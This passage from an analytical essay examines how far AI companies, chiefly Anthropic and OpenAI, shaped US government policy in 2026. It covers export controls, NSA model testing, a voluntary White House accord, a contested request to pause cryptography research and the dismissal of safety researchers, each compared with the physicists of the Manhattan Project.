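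Anthropic did much better at protecting itself. Before the end of March the California court had temporarily blocked the wider ban, which Anthropic expected to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The company also quickly regained access to officials. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials, it announced a programme to use a new model, Mythos, to defend computer systems. Ten days later Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House about using Mythos, but they did not get Anthropic its two limits. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had begun to use the model. Livermore's directors kept their access to officials in much the same way, by repeatedly producing new things that officials wanted.

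### The June export controls

The Commerce Department's June order against foreign users kept two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for everyone for nearly three weeks. Anthropic wanted to sell them again as soon as possible.

The two sides gave different accounts of why this happened. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the controls and that Anthropic still had not been told the reason when they ended. Yet the company said it had worked with regulators to strengthen its safety systems. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala) reports that, before restoring access in stages, the company added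 a new classifier, a program that screens a model's use, to block "exploit attempts".

These accounts are compatible if officials made their worry clear in conversation but never stated formal grounds. The order may also have been partly a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which had begun four months earlier. The timing is weak evidence for this because a different department issued the order, and other agencies had been keen to work with Anthropic since April.

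The government reversed its decision, as Anthropic wanted, but only after Anthropic had changed its product, and the company regained roughly what it had at the start of June. Its engineers presumably had a lot of say over how to meet the government's concern, so Anthropic may have influenced the terms of release, much as Hogness did when he rewrote Vandenberg's amendment in 1946. But if the new classifier made the models safer, that was largely because an outside regulator could stop sales. According to the seat-at-the-table argument, the builder pushes the government towards safety, but in June the government seems to have pushed Anthropic.

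### Testing by the intelligence agencies, and part-ownership

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them down. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. Trump has put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force on superintelligence. Clayton oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden role was almost certainly one reason Trump chose him.

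This account comes from one journalist, who does not name his sources or the models. If it is right, a company may need the government's unofficial permission to release a model it owns.

The NSA's reported role resembles the power to block risky models that Amodei called for in his June essay, but it may not be a result of his advocacy. An agency that protects the government's codes would want to test a model that might break them, whatever he had written. His proposal also relied on outside assessors, while the reported arrangement relies on an intelligence agency working in secret. That secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a decision was justified and for a company to appeal to the public against it. Groves had a similar advantage in 1946, when critics of his forecast could not see the secret information behind it.

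Both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have talked about the government owning part of the AI companies. Until the government makes a decision, the test of influence can't reveal much about these proposals. If the government ends up with a small stake like the one OpenAI reportedly suggested, OpenAI will look influential, but Trump's administration was already buying shares in other companies and might have taken the stake without the suggestion.

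### The "morally binding" accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump, Amodei of Anthropic, and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditor's findings. The companies and Trump also agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

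Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood "that they have to self-police". He planned to appoint about ten people to oversee the effort. Amodei was more cautious, telling reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

The signatories wanted different things. Anthropic asks governments for binding rules, so the accord gave it less than it wanted, and suited any company that preferred to avoid regulation better. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the companies signed as calls for tighter rules were growing. A voluntary agreement may have eased the pressure for a law.

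The companies do not seem to have influenced Trump much here. He spent the day praising the executives for the growth they would bring, and he would probably have preferred voluntary standards anyway. If so, he and most of the companies already agreed, and Anthropic, which wanted more, did not change his mind. The companies may have had more influence over the details. If their staff drafted the section on auditors, for example, they shaped the American position as directly as Oppenheimer did in 1946, though his plan was much more ambitious.

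The accord may also constrain the companies more than a voluntary document normally would. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Clayton said in December that it was critical for them to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". No court can enforce a moral commitment, but officials can decide for themselves that a company has broken one and use contracts and export controls against it.

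### The reported request to pause cryptography research

Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

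The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

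According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), by 8 December the NSA was disputing these reports and denying that it was slowing AI. The agency might have asked for a narrow pause without considering that to be slowing AI, but this is a guess. The request is best treated as well reported but contested.

The companies responded in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly reported them to the government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they announced no pause, and defended their testing as a way to give defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop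 adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also brought forward their own move to safer encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) focuses on this change.

The companies seem to have wanted to keep doing the research and to get everyone else to upgrade their encryption quickly. They clearly helped with the second. On 2 December the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private information from AI companies. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected, and that all three welcomed it. The new standards already existed because the government had been preparing for quantum computers, so the companies changed the timing of the policy more than its direction. The MAUD report had a similar effect in 1941. Both times, technical experts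 told officials about a danger the officials already cared about, and the officials acted soon afterwards.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of AI companies influencing the government towards safety. It depended on their building advanced models, because only someone with a very capable model could have discovered how close such models were to breaking encryption. A critic can fairly reply that the companies were warning about a danger they had helped create. The companies would answer that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is a version of the argument that the physicists made about Germany. It may be truer this time, but the physicists could not see how far behind Germany was, and the companies cannot see their rivals' progress either.

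Who prevailed on the pause itself is unknown. The companies could argue against one in public, which Manhattan Project scientists could not have done during the war, and the White House circulated their statement anyway. The companies gave the government much of the secrecy it reportedly wanted. They may not have needed much persuading, since Szilard and his colleagues also chose to withhold dangerous results in 1940, before any official required it.

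### Petitions and dismissals

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a petition asking for tools to pace AI development. Like the Chicago scientists of 1945, they were helping to build a technology whose use others would decide. But the Army could keep Szilard's petition secret and stop its circulation at Oak Ridge, while the AI workers could make their case in public. They were also asking for a way to slow development before anyone needed to use it, whereas Szilard was trying to change a decision officials had already made.

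The petition does not seem to have shaped the White House accord two months later. Internal controls, auditors and board committees may make a company more careful, but they do not let anyone slow the whole industry. The accord is a weak test of the workers' influence, because they may still sway their own employers or a later law.

Some workers also publicly opposed their employers' commercial interests. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, which stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit "in their personal capacities", according to Clearinghouse. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade groups also supported Anthropic. This coalition was as broad as the one that helped the young scientists in 1946, but it was addressing federal judges, who do not stand for election, and the panel ruled for the Pentagon.

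On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

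As in Oppenheimer's case, the OpenAI dispute was formally about trust and the handling of information, and the people in charge denied punishing anyone for their opinions. Historians distrust the AEC's explanation because they have the hearing transcript, the wiretap records and evidence of Strauss's hostility. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about OpenAI, so the resemblance doesn't make its denial as doubtful as the AEC's, and either account could be substantially right.

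The larger difference is that an employer dismissed the three researchers, while the government acted against Oppenheimer. The First Amendment restrains the government but not private employers, who do not have to hold a hearing or publish their reasons. In this respect the researchers had less protection than Oppenheimer, whose hearing was unfair but produced a record that critics of the decision could use.

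In other respects the three lost less than Oppenheimer did. The AEC's decision kept him away from atomic secrets everywhere, while OpenAI can only exclude people from OpenAI. They can work for a rival or an evaluator, and officials can consult them without overruling a government finding against them. But they lost access to OpenAI's unreleased models, the subject on which officials have the fewest other people to ask.
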